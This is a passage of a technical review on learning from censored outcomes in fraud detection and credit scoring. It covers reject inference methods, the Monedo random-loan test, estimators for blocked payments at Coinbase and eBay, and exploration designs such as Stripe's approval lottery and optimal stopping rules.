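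The formula gives too high a regret when a bank reports very few labels, because the loss per payment is limited. Suppose a bank handles 1% of a million payments and reports one label in 10,000, while all other banks report 90%. With 1,000 rules and constants omitted, the formula gives a regret of about 26,000. A learner that ignored this bank's labels could lose at most 10,000 on its payments and would have a regret of about 3,000 on the rest. Resler and Mansour's method for labels of varying quality likewise ignores labels below a chosen quality and accepts the worst possible loss on those rounds.

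Dhama also argues that organised attackers concentrate where labels are slowest and least reliable, such as cross-border payments with long disputes. This is the right strategy in the worst-case analysis. Resler and Mansour prove their lower bound using a problem in which one action is better than the others only when the labels are noisy. Dhama's theorem for this case multiplies the regret bound by the square root of the number of feature combinations in the slow region. The proof doesn't justify this factor, which is infinite if a feature such as the amount can take any value. Dhama also concludes that regret can be arbitrarily worse than the network average suggests, but regret on the slow payments can't exceed their number.

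Dhama presents the claim about real attackers as something fraud practitioners already know and gives no data for it. Measurements by Nguyen and colleagues support it only indirectly. After the first fraud on a card, more than 90% of cards had another transaction within a day and about 66% had at least four more. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that thieves use stolen cards quickly, though the counts include the cardholder's own purchases. Thieves who hurry are probably trying to beat detection, but the data do not compare places where labels arrive quickly with places where they arrive slowly. That comparison would be difficult because the places with the slowest reports also record the smallest share of their fraud.

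## Inferring the outcomes of blocked cases

Lenders and payment firms often try to infer the outcomes of blocked cases without approving more of them. Every method for doing this relies on an assumption about outcomes that nobody observed, and few of these methods have been tested against the real outcomes of blocked cases.

### Labelling rejected applicants

Reject inference usually means giving rejected applicants made-up outcomes and adding them to the training data. The crudest version labels them all as defaulters. Another, hard cut-off augmentation, trains a model on the accepted applicants, uses it to score the rejected ones, and labels those who score above a threshold as defaulters.

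Labels made this way contain no new evidence about who repays. This is exact for logistic regression, which is fitted by finding the weights at which the sum of (p − y)x over all cases is zero, where p is the predicted probability of default, y the outcome and x the features. Suppose the lender adds each rejected applicant with the model's own prediction as a fractional label, so that y = p. Every new term is then zero, and the weights don't change. Hard labels do change the weights, but only because they round the model's predictions, so that an applicant with a 60% predicted chance of default is treated as certain to default.

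Parcelling sorts rejected applicants into bands by score, assumes a default rate for each band, and randomly labels that share of the band as defaulters. The lender can set the rate higher than for accepted applicants with the same scores, in case the rejected ones are riskier in ways the score misses. For example, if accepted applicants in a band default 20% of the time and the lender assumes rejected ones are 1.5 times as risky, it labels 300 of 1,000 rejected applicants as defaulters. The choice of factor affects the model, but the lender can't tell from repayment records whether it should be 1 or 2. If the lender used the same score to reject these applicants, the band contains no accepted ones, and the lender has to guess the 20% as well.

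Self-learning labels only the rejected applicants with very high or very low scores, adds them to the training data, retrains, and repeats. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that a model can be overconfident about applicants unlike those it was trained on, and that each round builds on the errors of the previous one. Their own version, bias-aware self-learning, tries to limit this:

1. It drops the rejected applicants who least resemble the accepted ones, because predictions for them are unreliable. It also drops those who resemble them most, because they add little.
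2. It takes a random sample of the rest and scores them with logistic regression, which is less likely to overfit than the final model.
3. It labels the safest few as good and a larger number of the riskiest as bad, because rejected applicants default more often.
4. It trains the final scorecard, a more flexible model made of decision trees, on the accepted applicants and the newly labelled ones.
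5. It repeats the process until the scorecard's estimated performance stops improving.

The method deliberately leaves most rejected applicants unlabelled. Kozodoi and colleagues found that labelling more of them made the training data more representative, but errors in the labels made the scorecard less accurate. The method assumes that a model trained on accepted applicants correctly predicts the outcomes of rejected applicants who have the most extreme scores and are not too different from the accepted ones.

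### A test against randomly approved loans

Kozodoi and colleagues could check these methods because the lender Monedo had approved some loans at random. Their data cover 59,593 applications for small loans in Spain, of which Monedo approved 39,579 by its usual process and 1,967 at random, and rejected 18,047. Each application has 2,409 features. A loan counts as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

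Of the loans accepted in the usual way, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of the randomly approved ones. Monedo normally accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random loans are typical of all applicants, 73% to 84% of the rejected applicants would have had bad loans.

The table shows how scorecards trained in different ways performed on the randomly approved loans. AUC again measures how well a model ranks applicants, and the last column is the average share of bad loans if the lender accepts the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

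| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Meng and Schmidt's linked probability models | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Hard cut-off augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman's two-step method | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Weight the accepted applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
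| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every rejected applicant as bad harmed results the most, even though most of them would have defaulted. The established methods reduced the share of bad loans by at most 0.4 percentage points, while bias-aware self-learning reduced it by 1.8 points.

The sample is small for measuring a gain of that size. Accepting 30% of 1,967 applicants gives 590 loans, and a 24% rate measured on 590 loans has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The difference between two methods can be measured more precisely, because both are applied to the same applicants. Bias-aware self-learning also outperformed the alternatives in statistical tests, but the 100 trials behind those tests reuse the same 1,967 loans.

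Kozodoi and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew every outcome. Missing outcomes raised the share of bad loans by about 6 percentage points, and their method removed about a quarter of that increase. It helped only when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants. Heckman's method did better when staff replaced more than 20% of the scorecard's decisions for reasons missing from the data. It did very badly when the scorecard decided everything, as it did at Monedo.

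### Why tests on accepted applicants mislead

Most studies of reject inference have no loans granted at random, so they test on accepted applicants, which can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose a lender accepts the 300 of 1,000 applicants that its current model ranks safest, and 60 of them (20%) default. A new model then picks the safest 30% of those 300, and 9 of these 90 (10%) turn out to be defaulters. The default rate would appear to halve even if the new model ranked all the applicants exactly as the old one did. In use, that model would accept the same 300 applicants, and the default rate would again be 20%.

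In the simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on accepted applicants predicted that 1.4% of loans would go bad, when the true figure was 21%. Such a test is also a poor way to judge reject inference, because the inferred labels mostly change predictions for kinds of applicant that the test leaves out.

Their alternative, Bayesian evaluation, adds rejected applicants to the test:

1. Take a sample of accepted and rejected applicants in the same proportions as among all applicants.
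2. Give each rejected applicant a random outcome, using the default probability from an existing scorecard.
3. Calculate the performance measure on the whole sample.
4. Repeat with new random outcomes and average the results until the average settles.

On the Monedo data, they compared each method's estimates with the scorecard's actual performance on the random loans. The typical errors were:

| Evaluation method | Error in AUC | Error in the share of bad loans |
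|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Weight the accepted applicants | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

Ignoring rejected applicants when testing a model causes an AUC error almost seven times as large as the 0.018 AUC gain from bias-aware self-learning. A lender that tests only on accepted applicants therefore has little chance of telling which training method is better.

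Bayesian evaluation assumes that the existing scorecard's probabilities are roughly right for rejected applicants. In simulations, it still did better than ignoring rejected applicants when those probabilities were badly wrong. But it is a poor way to discover that a scorecard wrongly rejects a whole group. The scorecard supplies the default probabilities for that group, so a new model that accepts the group will look worse even if the group's members would repay.

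To estimate the effect on profit, Kozodoi and colleagues assumed an average loan of 375 dollars and interest of 17.33%. If a share d of loans goes bad and the lender loses a share L of what each of these borrowers owes, the average profit per loan is

375 × 1.1733 × (1 − dL) − 375.

With d = 23.9% and L = 50%, that is about 12 dollars. Profit reaches zero when 29.5% of loans go bad. A lender that underestimates defaults can easily accept so many applicants that it loses money, so better evaluation can be worth more than a better scorecard.

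In their calculation, bias-aware self-learning added at most 2.07 cents per dollar lent, and using Bayesian evaluation to choose how many applicants to accept added at most 5.67 cents. For a 50% loss on bad loans, they put the gains at 2.97 and 29.27 dollars per loan, and describe the second as an eight percent improvement in profit. But 29.27 dollars is about 8% of the 375 dollars lent, and more than twice the 12-dollar profit above. It also exceeds their own maximum, since 5.67 cents per dollar comes to 21 dollars on such a loan. The eight percent figure is therefore unreliable, although the maximum gain from Bayesian evaluation is still larger than that from self-learning.

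### Dhama's sequential estimator

In *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, Dhama proposes a method that starts from a model's prediction and corrects it with the labels that do arrive. The method treats approval, reporting and arrival before training as three stages that a label must pass, with probabilities e, r and p, so the chance of having a label is q = e × r × p.

In the simplest version, the estimate for a payment is

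f(x) + (O/q) · (Y − f(x)),

where f(x) is the predicted fraud probability, O is 1 if the label is available and 0 if not, and Y is the label. The difference Y − f(x) is the residual. Dividing it by q is the inverse-propensity weighting described earlier.

Suppose 1,000 similar payments have a true fraud rate of 8%, but the model predicts 5%. The bank approves 50% of them at random, 80% of those get a report, and 75% of the reports arrive in time, so q is 0.3. Of the 300 labelled payments, 24 are fraudulent. The model predicted 15, so the residuals add up to 9, and dividing by 0.3 gives 30. Spread over 1,000 payments, this adds 3 percentage points to the prediction and gives the correct 8%. If the prediction had been right, the residuals would have averaged zero whatever value the bank used for q. The estimate is therefore right if either the prediction or q is right.

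The full version allows new information to arrive between the stages, such as the result of a challenge:

μ₀ + (A/e)(μ₁ − μ₀) + (AR/er)(μ₂ − μ₁) + (ARM/erp)(Y − μ₂).

A, R and M are 1 if the payment passed the approval, reporting and arrival stages, respectively. The predicted fraud rates μ₀, μ₁ and μ₂ use the information available before approval, after approval and after reporting. Dhama calls the estimator triply robust because it needs either the right probability or the right predictions at each of the three stages. For example, a network might know its approval probabilities well but have to rely on predictions for the reporting stage.

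Dhama corrects wrong labels by replacing Y with (Y − ε₀₁)/(1 − ε₁₀ − ε₀₁), where ε₀₁ and ε₁₀ are the error rates from the regret bound. These rates have to come from another source, such as an audit.

The reporting stage assumes that, among similar approved payments, a fraud and an honest payment are equally likely to get a label. But cardholders report frauds, and hardly anyone reports that a payment was honest. Suppose a bank approves 1,000 payments, 80 of them fraudulent, and cardholders report 60 of the frauds. If the bank treats only the reported payments as labelled, every label is "fraud". If it treats the other 940 as honest, it gets a fraud rate of 6%. It could then treat the 20 unreported frauds as wrong labels, with ε₁₀ = 25%, and get the correct rate of 0.06/0.75 = 8%. But, as before, the bank can't learn that 25% from the fraud reports.

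Like any weighting method, this one needs overlap, because it divides by e. If a bank always declines some kind of payment, O is always 0 for that kind, so the correction disappears, leaving only the prediction f(x). Dhama acknowledges that if a bank blocks a whole merchant category, for example, the estimates for that category would be pure extrapolation. Under a fixed threshold, the same is true of every declined payment.

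Dhama suggests estimating e by training a classifier on past approval decisions. This can hide the problem, because a classifier may give a declined payment an approval probability of 10% even though the rule would never approve it.

Late labels cause the same difficulty. Dhama calculates the best compromise between waiting for labels and training on recent payments. In the example of a typical card network, the error after a wait of d days is

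0.0308/(1 − e^(−0.03d)) + 0.001d,

plus a constant (here e is the base of natural logarithms). Dhama concludes that the network should hardly wait at all. But with no wait, no labels have arrived and the first term is infinite. The conclusion comes from an approximation that does not hold for these figures. Minimising the formula exactly gives a wait of about 31 days, which is still much shorter than the 77 to 120 days that Dhama estimates for uncorrected labels.

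Dhama did not test the estimator on data and says that direct validation is impossible because the true outcomes are missing. The suggested diagnostics, such as checking whether the estimate changes with the waiting time, use the same censored records. Simpler estimators that combine predictions and weights in a similar way have done badly in lending tests. On Monedo's random loans, one such estimate of the share of bad loans was off by 11.7 points, while an estimate that ignored rejected applicants was off by 3.6. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute the poor result to the large number of features and the changes needed to adapt the method to lending.

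### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

When several people decide similar cases, the more lenient ones approve some cases that stricter ones would block, so the outcomes of those cases can be observed. Suppose two fraud analysts each receive 10,000 payments, assigned at random. The lenient analyst approves 9,500, of which 95 prove fraudulent. The strict analyst approves 9,000, of which 60 prove fraudulent. If the lenient analyst approves everything the strict one would, plus 500 more, those extra payments contain about 95 − 60 = 35 frauds. That is 7%, below the 9.1% cut-off, which suggests the strict analyst should have approved them too, but the estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the true rate could be above the cut-off.

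This reasoning depends on the lottery making the two sets of payments alike and on the two analysts ranking payments in much the same order. If the strict analyst approves some payments that the lenient one declines, the difference of 35 frauds no longer describes a single group of 500 payments.

Lakkaraju and colleagues, who named the selective labels problem, tested algorithms with a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency. In this example, the algorithm would start with the 9,500 payments that the lenient analyst approved and decline the 500 it scores as riskiest. That leaves 9,000 payments, as many as the strict analyst approved, all with known outcomes. If 45 of them are frauds, the algorithm does better than the strict analyst, who approved 60. The comparison assumes that the algorithm would also have declined the 500 payments that the lenient analyst declined.

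Neither calculation provides information about the payments that even the lenient analyst declines. The comparison also requires decision-makers who differ in leniency, so a bank that applies one automatic rule to every payment cannot make it with its current records alone. The bank could use records from an earlier period with a looser threshold, or from another bank, but thieves change their methods over time and look for banks that let their payments through. As a result, the two groups of payments would differ in more than the leniency of the decision.

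### Retraining for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues avoid choosing a single outcome for rejected applicants. Their method, robust retraining, uses the ordinary training loss for accepted applicants and a near-worst-case loss for rejected ones. For a rejected applicant whose repayment probability lies between l and u, the loss is

ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)).

Here ℓ₀ is the loss if the applicant would default, and Δ is the change in loss if the applicant would repay instead. If the true repayment probability is α, the expected loss is ℓ₀ + αΔ. The formula is at least as large as this expected loss for any α between l and u, and exceeds the largest expected loss in that range by at most log 2, or about 0.69. It is also smooth, so standard fitting methods can minimise it.

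In the earlier example with a single weight θ, every applicant would repay, but ordinary retraining gives the rejected nine in ten, who have x = −1, only a 5% chance of repaying. If the lender knows nothing about them, l is 0 and u is 1, and robust retraining minimises

log(1 + e^(−θ)) + 0.9 log(1 + e^θ).

The minimum is at θ = 0.105, where the rejected applicants have a predicted 47% chance of repaying. This prediction is far better, but the lender still rejects them because it accepts only applicants with θx ≥ 0. If the lender also knew that at least one in nine of the rejected applicants would repay, the best weight would be 0 and it would accept everyone.

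To narrow the range between l and u, Valdrighi and colleagues assume a limit on how quickly the repayment probability changes as the features change. The same idea applies to the merchant who blocks every payment over 1,000 dollars. Suppose the fraud rate is 5% at 1,000 dollars and changes by at most one percentage point per 200 dollars. At 1,200 dollars it must be between 4% and 6%, so approving is right. The upper end of the range reaches the 9.1% cut-off at about 1,820 dollars. At 3,000 dollars the range is 0% to 15%, which is too wide to determine whether to approve.

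One round of robust retraining provably gives weights close to those that full information would give. For a linear model with the usual logistic loss, the distance is at most (R/γ) times the average of the range u − l over all applicants, counting accepted applicants as zero. R bounds the size of the features, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves. Rejecting fewer applicants or narrowing the range therefore improves the guarantee.

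In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, robust retraining ended closer to the full-information model than retraining on accepted applicants did. The simulation provided every outcome, so the test did not rely on censored data. A doubly robust estimator diverged, possibly because fixed thresholds violate its assumptions.

The simulation also gave robust retraining the correct limit on how quickly repayment changes. Setting this limit 50% too high or too low left the loss after 400 rounds at 0.336, which suggests that the limit need not be exact, at least in this simulated market. Under a fixed threshold, though, a lender cannot infer the limit from accepted applicants' outcomes, so in one experiment Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from a few randomly accepted applicants.

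### Filling in blocked payments

Payment firms can estimate the fraud rate among blocked payments from a virtual control group of similar payments that settled. The estimate assumes that blocked and settled payments with the same recorded features have the same fraud rate. A fixed threshold for blocking leaves no exact matches, so the firm has to use settled payments just on the other side of it.

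A firm can check this approach by simulating a stricter rule on past payments. It treats some approved payments as blocked, estimates their fraud rate from the other approved payments, and compares the estimate with their recorded outcomes. This tests the approach only on payments that the firm approved.

In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) ran a check of this kind at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. A language model gives each payment a risk level from 1 to 5 based on the customer's recent history, and the system blocks levels 4 and 5. Each week, a second model proposes rules to block some level-3 payments and release some level-4 ones. The system decides which blocked payments are safe to release by estimating their fraud rate from settled level-3 payments that mostly turned out to be honest.

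The test data were 16,140 payments over nine weeks, 813 of them fraudulent. Tan and colleagues compared the usual system with a version that used the true outcomes of the level-4 payments, which they call an oracle. Both versions chose the same family of release rules, but the estimates led to a slightly broader rule:

| Version | Payments blocked | Frauds caught, relative to a standard decision-tree model |
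|---|---|---|
| Estimates from level-3 payments | 6.08% | +12.3 points |
| True outcomes | 6.55% | +15.0 points |

The differences amount to about 75 extra payments approved using the estimates, of which about 22, or roughly three in ten, were fraudulent. The proportion would be lower in real traffic, because the test data include every confirmed fraud but only some of the honest payments.

The true outcomes were available only because Coinbase's existing fraud system had allowed all 16,140 payments. The check therefore relies on censored data, and it shows how well the method estimates the outcomes of payments the new system would block, but not of those the existing system blocked. Tan and colleagues call the estimate a practical proxy and say the agreement does not mean that the estimate identifies the outcomes of individual blocked payments.

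In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train eBay's fraud system directly on blocked payments. The system uses reinforcement learning, adjusting its decisions to increase a numerical reward. It decides whether to block a payment at two points, before and after the card issuer authorises it. A language model writes programs to calculate the reward, and the researchers keep the one that performs best.

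For about 2.06 million approved payments, the reward depends on whether the payment proved fraudulent. For the 3.91 million that an older system blocked, the program rewards blocking if the newest risk model's score is above a threshold and approving if it is below. The threshold ranges from 0.45 for the riskiest group of buyers to 0.70 for low-risk ones. Qu and colleagues offered the language model 14 signals, including the older scores that led to the original blocks, but the final program uses only the newest score and the buyer group. This method is close to hard cut-off augmentation, and it depends on the newest score being accurate for payments that the older system blocked.

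They tested the system on payments from April to July 2026. The table shows how much of the money that each system blocked was fraudulent, at three levels of fraud caught:

| Share of fraud caught, by value | Existing model | Trained on approved payments only | Trained on approved and blocked payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47.1% | 50.4% | 55.2% |
| 85% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 35.9% |

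The gain varied by month. When the systems caught 80% of fraud, the one trained on blocked payments did better than the one trained only on approved payments in all four months. When they caught 90%, it did worse in three of the four.

Qu and colleagues measured fraud by chargebacks recorded up to 1 September, and a blocked payment can't have a chargeback. The test therefore covers only payments that eBay's systems let through. It shows that training on blocked payments helped the system find fraud among approved ones. It doesn't show whether the system would release the right blocked payments. Some labels were probably missing even for approved payments, because those made at the end of July had only about a month to produce a chargeback.

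## Approving some cases in order to learn

The tests at Coinbase and eBay covered only payments that an earlier system had let through. To learn about the rest, a firm has to approve some payments that its rule would decline. It can approve a small random share of them, record each payment's chance of approval, and use it to weight the outcomes.

### Stripe's random approvals

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud system, begins by comparing two models trained a year apart. The first learned from payments made between January and September and passed its checks on October's payments. It went into use at the end of December, after a two-month gap that gave cardholders time to dispute fraudulent payments. From then on, the system blocked every payment with a fraud score above 50 out of 100. A year later, the same procedure produced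 a much worse model. The first model had been blocking the fraud it recognised all year, so the second had to learn from the payments that got through. Manapat doubts that changes in thieves' behaviour explain so large a drop.

Stripe's first remedy was a lottery:

1. If the score is 50 or lower, approve the payment.
2. If the score is above 50, approve it anyway with a probability of 5%, and otherwise block it.
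3. Log the score, the probability, what the rule alone would have done, and what the system did.
4. When the outcomes arrive, weight each approved payment by 1/probability, which is 20 for a lottery winner.

Manapat illustrates this with invented figures. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50. The lottery approves 5,000 of them, and 4,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent. So about 80% of the rule's blocks are correct, and the high-scoring payments contain about 4,000 × 20 = 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50, so without the lottery the rule would catch 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. The lottery lets 4,000 of those frauds through, which lowers the share stopped to 84%.

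The same log can test rules that Stripe has never used. Take four approved payments:

| Score | Chance of approval | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Honest | 1 |
| 45 | 100% | Fraud | 1 |
| 60 | 25% | Honest | 4 |
| 65 | 20% | Fraud | 5 |

Blocking above 50 would stop payments with a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so 56% of the blocks would be correct. Blocking above 62 would stop only the last payment, so every block would be correct, and the share of fraud caught would stay at 5/6. Four payments are too few to draw conclusions from, but with millions of rows a firm can compare any number of models and thresholds this way, whereas an ordinary split test compares only the versions it runs. The firm also trains new models on the same rows with the same weights.

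The calculation assumes that the payments are independent, but a thief whose payment fails may try the same card ten times. With a separate 5% draw for each attempt, the chance that at least one is approved is about 40%. Manapat proposes drawing once per checkout session and applying the result to every attempt in it.

### What a label costs

The bank in the earlier example always declines 20,000 payments out of a million. Suppose that 60% of them are fraudulent, though the bank doesn't know this. If it approves 1% of them at random, it gets 200 outcomes, each with a weight of 100. The standard error of the estimated fraud rate is

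√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

About 120 of the 200 payments are frauds, which cost 12,000. The other 80 are honest, and approving them saves 800 in wrong declines. The experiment therefore costs 11,200, or 56 per outcome.

| Share approved | Outcomes seen | Standard error | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 11 points | 1,120 |
| 1% | 200 | 3.5 points | 11,200 |
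| 4% | 800 | 1.7 points | 44,800 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1.1 points | 112,000 |

Halving the error costs four times as much, but the bank may not need a precise figure. Even 20 outcomes, about 12 of them frauds, are enough to show that the group's average fraud rate is above the 9.1% cut-off.

It costs the bank more to find out whether it should approve some kinds of payment that it now declines. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 declined payments come from a merchant type with a fraud rate of 5%. A 1% lottery picks about ten of them, and most likely none or one is fraudulent. A merchant type exactly at the cut-off would also give none or one about three times in four, so the bank can't tell whether this type is below the cut-off.

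If the bank instead approved 10% of that merchant type's payments, it would see 100 outcomes and save about 450, because approving each of these payments costs 5 on average and declining it costs 9.5. Exploration costs money only where the rule was right to decline. The bank doesn't know in advance where that is, so it has to design a lottery around a guess about where the rule is wrong.

### Approving more near the cut-off

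Stripe guessed that the blocked payments most worth approving are near the threshold. A payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, while one with a score of 51 might well be honest. Manapat replaces the flat 5% with a probability of approval that falls as the score rises, to perhaps one in 10,000 for the highest scores. The risk team might set a fixed sum to lose each month and use the curve to allocate it across scores.

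If half of the 20,000 declined payments have a fraud rate of 25% and the other half 95%, approving a payment costs on average 17.5 more than declining it in the first half and 94.5 more in the second. With a flat 1% lottery, 84% of the cost comes from the second half. Approving 4% of the first half and 0.4% of the second costs slightly less in total and cuts the standard error of the estimated fraud rate in the first half from 4.3 percentage points to 2.2. The standard error in the second half rises from 2.2 points to 3.4, which hardly matters when the fraud rate is 95%.

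The drawback is that uneven weights can make estimates unstable. When Stripe first tracked its results over a rolling 90-day window, the figures jumped whenever a payment approved with a probability of 1 in 10,000 entered or left the window.

Bounded exploration avoids such weights by approving no one who scores more than a certain distance below the threshold. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2021) describes a lender that accepts every applicant who scores above θ, and accepts those who score between a lower bound and θ with probability ε. The lender knows the shape of the distribution of defaulters' scores but starts with a wrong estimate of its position, and the lower bound moves as the estimate improves.

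Suppose defaulters' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The lender believes the mean is 50, and θ is 60. It sets the lower bound at 40, so it expects half of the defaulters between 40 and 60 to score below 50. If the mean is really 55, only 39% of them do, and the median score in that range is about 52. The lender moves its estimate to 52, sets a new lower bound, and repeats. The estimate stops moving only when it reaches 55. To keep the sample balanced, the lender uses only a share ε of the outcomes above θ for these updates.

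Yang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth if the curves have a single peak and one unknown parameter. A lender that never explores always ends up with an estimate that is too high. In simulations with normal curves, a lender that could accept anyone corrected its estimates faster than one with bounded exploration and made fewer wrong decisions. When the researchers weighted each mistake by the applicant's distance from the threshold, the bounded lender did better. Bounded exploration is therefore worth using when distant mistakes are much worse than near ones.

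Another test used census records, with income above 50,000 dollars as the outcome. The method corrected most of the estimates, but the data contained only 1,080 high earners who were not White, and the estimate for that group was still wrong at the end. Combining several features into one score reduced performance by about 5%.

The lender sees no outcomes for applicants as long as they fall below the lower bound. It again has to extrapolate, inferring their outcomes from the assumed shape of the curve. If a cluster of good borrowers has very low scores, the lender will not discover it.

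### Rules that decline nothing for certain

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, take the opposite view and require every kind of case to have some chance of approval. They call such a rule an exploring policy. It makes the decision-maker responsible for ensuring that the overlap condition holds, instead of assuming that it holds in the data.

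Their first result concerns a learner that changes its rule only when it finds errors in its own records. If it starts with a threshold that is too strict and the cases it accepts contain no errors, it never reaches the best threshold, even though it could choose that threshold. To show the effect of a strict start, they simulated a bank that knows applicants' FICO scores (the standard American credit scores) and wants at least 70% of its loans repaid. The bank lends above some starting score, fits a logistic model to 10,000 sampled cases, and then uses the model to make its decisions. Starting scores of 650 or more led to nearly useless decisions, however much data the bank collected.

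Under an exploring policy, propensity weighting correctly estimates the profit of any other rule. The best rule is a sharp threshold, so it does not explore. But a bank can get as close to that rule as it likes by approving everything the rule would approve and a small enough share of the rest.

The semi-logistic rule, which Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, includes among the exploring policies, applies this idea to a learned score z. It approves every case with z of 0 or more, and approves the others with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If z is the gap in log-odds between a payment and the cut-off, a payment with a fraud probability of 25% has a 23% chance of approval, and one with 95% has a chance of 0.5%. In the example with two halves of 10,000 payments, the designs compare like this:

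| Design | Approved in the 25% half | Approved in the 95% half | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 1% of everything | 100 | 100 | 11,200 |
| Approve 4% and 0.4% | 400 | 40 | 10,780 |
| Approve 6% near the cut-off only | 600 | 0 | 10,500 |
| Semi-logistic rule | 2,308 | 52 | 45,300 |

The semi-logistic rule costs four times as much here because its formula doesn't include a budget. Steeper scores would reduce the cost. For instance, doubling z lowers the chance of approving a case with a 25% chance of payment to 8%. Kilbertus and colleagues found that learning a decision rule directly did better than setting a threshold on a prediction model, on both simulated and real data. But their objective counts only the quality of the final rule, not the losses incurred while learning it.

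### When to stop exploring

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, puts those losses into the objective. The setting is a single group with an unknown share of good outcomes. Each later decision counts for slightly less than the one before, by a factor γ. With n outcomes on record and an estimated honest share q, the value of the group is

V(n, q) = max{ q − c + γ · [average of V after the next outcome], 0 }.

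Here c is the honest share at which approving and declining have the same expected payoff, which is 10/11 for the payments in this report's examples. The term q − c is the immediate gain from approving, and the term in brackets is the value of what the next outcome might show. Declining is worth 0 and, as under a greedy rule, is permanent.

The best policy is therefore a stopping rule with no randomness. It approves every case until the group's record falls below a limit, then declines the group for good. The limit starts lenient and tightens towards c as outcomes accumulate, because each new outcome adds less information than the one before.

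A simpler version, with only two possible fraud rates, can be solved by hand. Suppose a merchant type has a fraud rate of either 5% or 15%, and the bank considers both equally likely. The bank's average estimate is 10%, so approving costs 1 more than declining, and a greedy rule would never approve a payment. With γ at 0.99, so that the future counts for about 100 payments, the bank should keep approving as long as the chance that the rate is 5% stays above about 19%. One early fraud lowers that chance to 25%, and the bank keeps approving. Two frauds in the first eight payments make it stop.

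Even this policy shuts out a merchant type with a 5% rate roughly one time in six, because avoiding that risk would lose more than the discounted future gains are worth. When Wei instead drops the discount and maximises the average reward over an endless sequence, the best policies approve with a probability above zero whatever the record, because any fixed number of bad approvals has no effect on that average.

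A bank with several kinds of payment can run a separate stopping rule for each. In *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, Wei (2021) extends the analysis to cases with features and works out how fast the limit tightens. Separate rules share no information, so a bank with thousands of rare combinations of features would take losses to learn about each one separately.

*Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (Kiatsupaibul, Chansiripas and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender in that position. Applicants came from four groups whose default patterns had nothing in common. In the more realistic version, the lender made 10 loans in each round from 100 new applicants, gaining 0.2 on a good loan and losing 0.8 on a bad one. Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling both beat the greedy lender when defaults followed the logistic formula that all the lenders assumed.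 When a neural network generated the defaults instead, the wrong formula limited every lender's results, and exploration could not make up for it.

### How much exploration an error guarantee needs

A generalisation bound limits the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new cases. *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* derives such bounds by asking how well a lender knows the distribution of scores among good and bad borrowers. The lender starts with n random cases with known outcomes, of which m fall below its threshold, and then collects more outcomes only above it. If m/n happens to match the true share α below the threshold, the bound on the chance that the estimated distribution is off by more than η somewhere contains the term

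2 · exp(−2mη²/α²).

This term does not depend on the number of new outcomes. With 100 starting cases, half of them below the threshold, and η at 5 percentage points, it equals 2e^(−1), or 74%, and adding ten million loans above the threshold does not change it. Standard bounds ignore this. In a simulation with 50,000 new applicants, several of these bounds fell below the model's true error.

Exploration replaces the fixed term in the bound with one that shrinks. In an example with 8,000 starting cases and 40,000 new ones, the lender had to accept about 10% of the applicants in the exploration range before the bound improved at all. Accepting about 20% made the bound nearly as tight as accepting everyone in the range. With one assumed cost of bad loans, the best share to accept was 11.75%.

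These shares are far above Stripe's one in 10,000, but they don't show that a small lottery is useless. The bound gets worse at first because the proof has to join three separately estimated pieces of the distribution instead of two. A lender could always ignore the extra outcomes and keep the old bound. The 10% figure is the point at which this method of proof starts to benefit from them. A firm that only wants the fraud rate of one declined group can use the much smaller samples worked out above.

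### Choosing which cases to investigate

Some firms learn about fraud by investigating cases instead of approving them. An insurer discovers fraud only in the claims it investigates, so the outcomes of claims that look innocent stay hidden. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, compare the usual practice, investigating the claims with the highest predicted fraud probability, to a random draw in which a claim's chance of selection is proportional to that probability. They call a selection strategy consistent if the model's estimates converge to the true values as investigations accumulate.

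In their simulation, each claim has two features between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of fraud are θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. Both weights are truly 1, and the insurer initially guesses 2 and 1. The usual strategy picked the claim with both features at 1 every time. Its outcomes depend only on the sum of the weights, so the insurer learns that the sum is 2 but nothing about the difference, which stays at the initial guess of 1. The estimates therefore approach 1.5 and 0.5. The insurer then estimates an 82% fraud probability for a claim with features (1, 0) and 62% for one with (0, 1), when both are truly 73%. The random draw chose varied claims, and its estimates converged to the true weights over 1,000 investigations.

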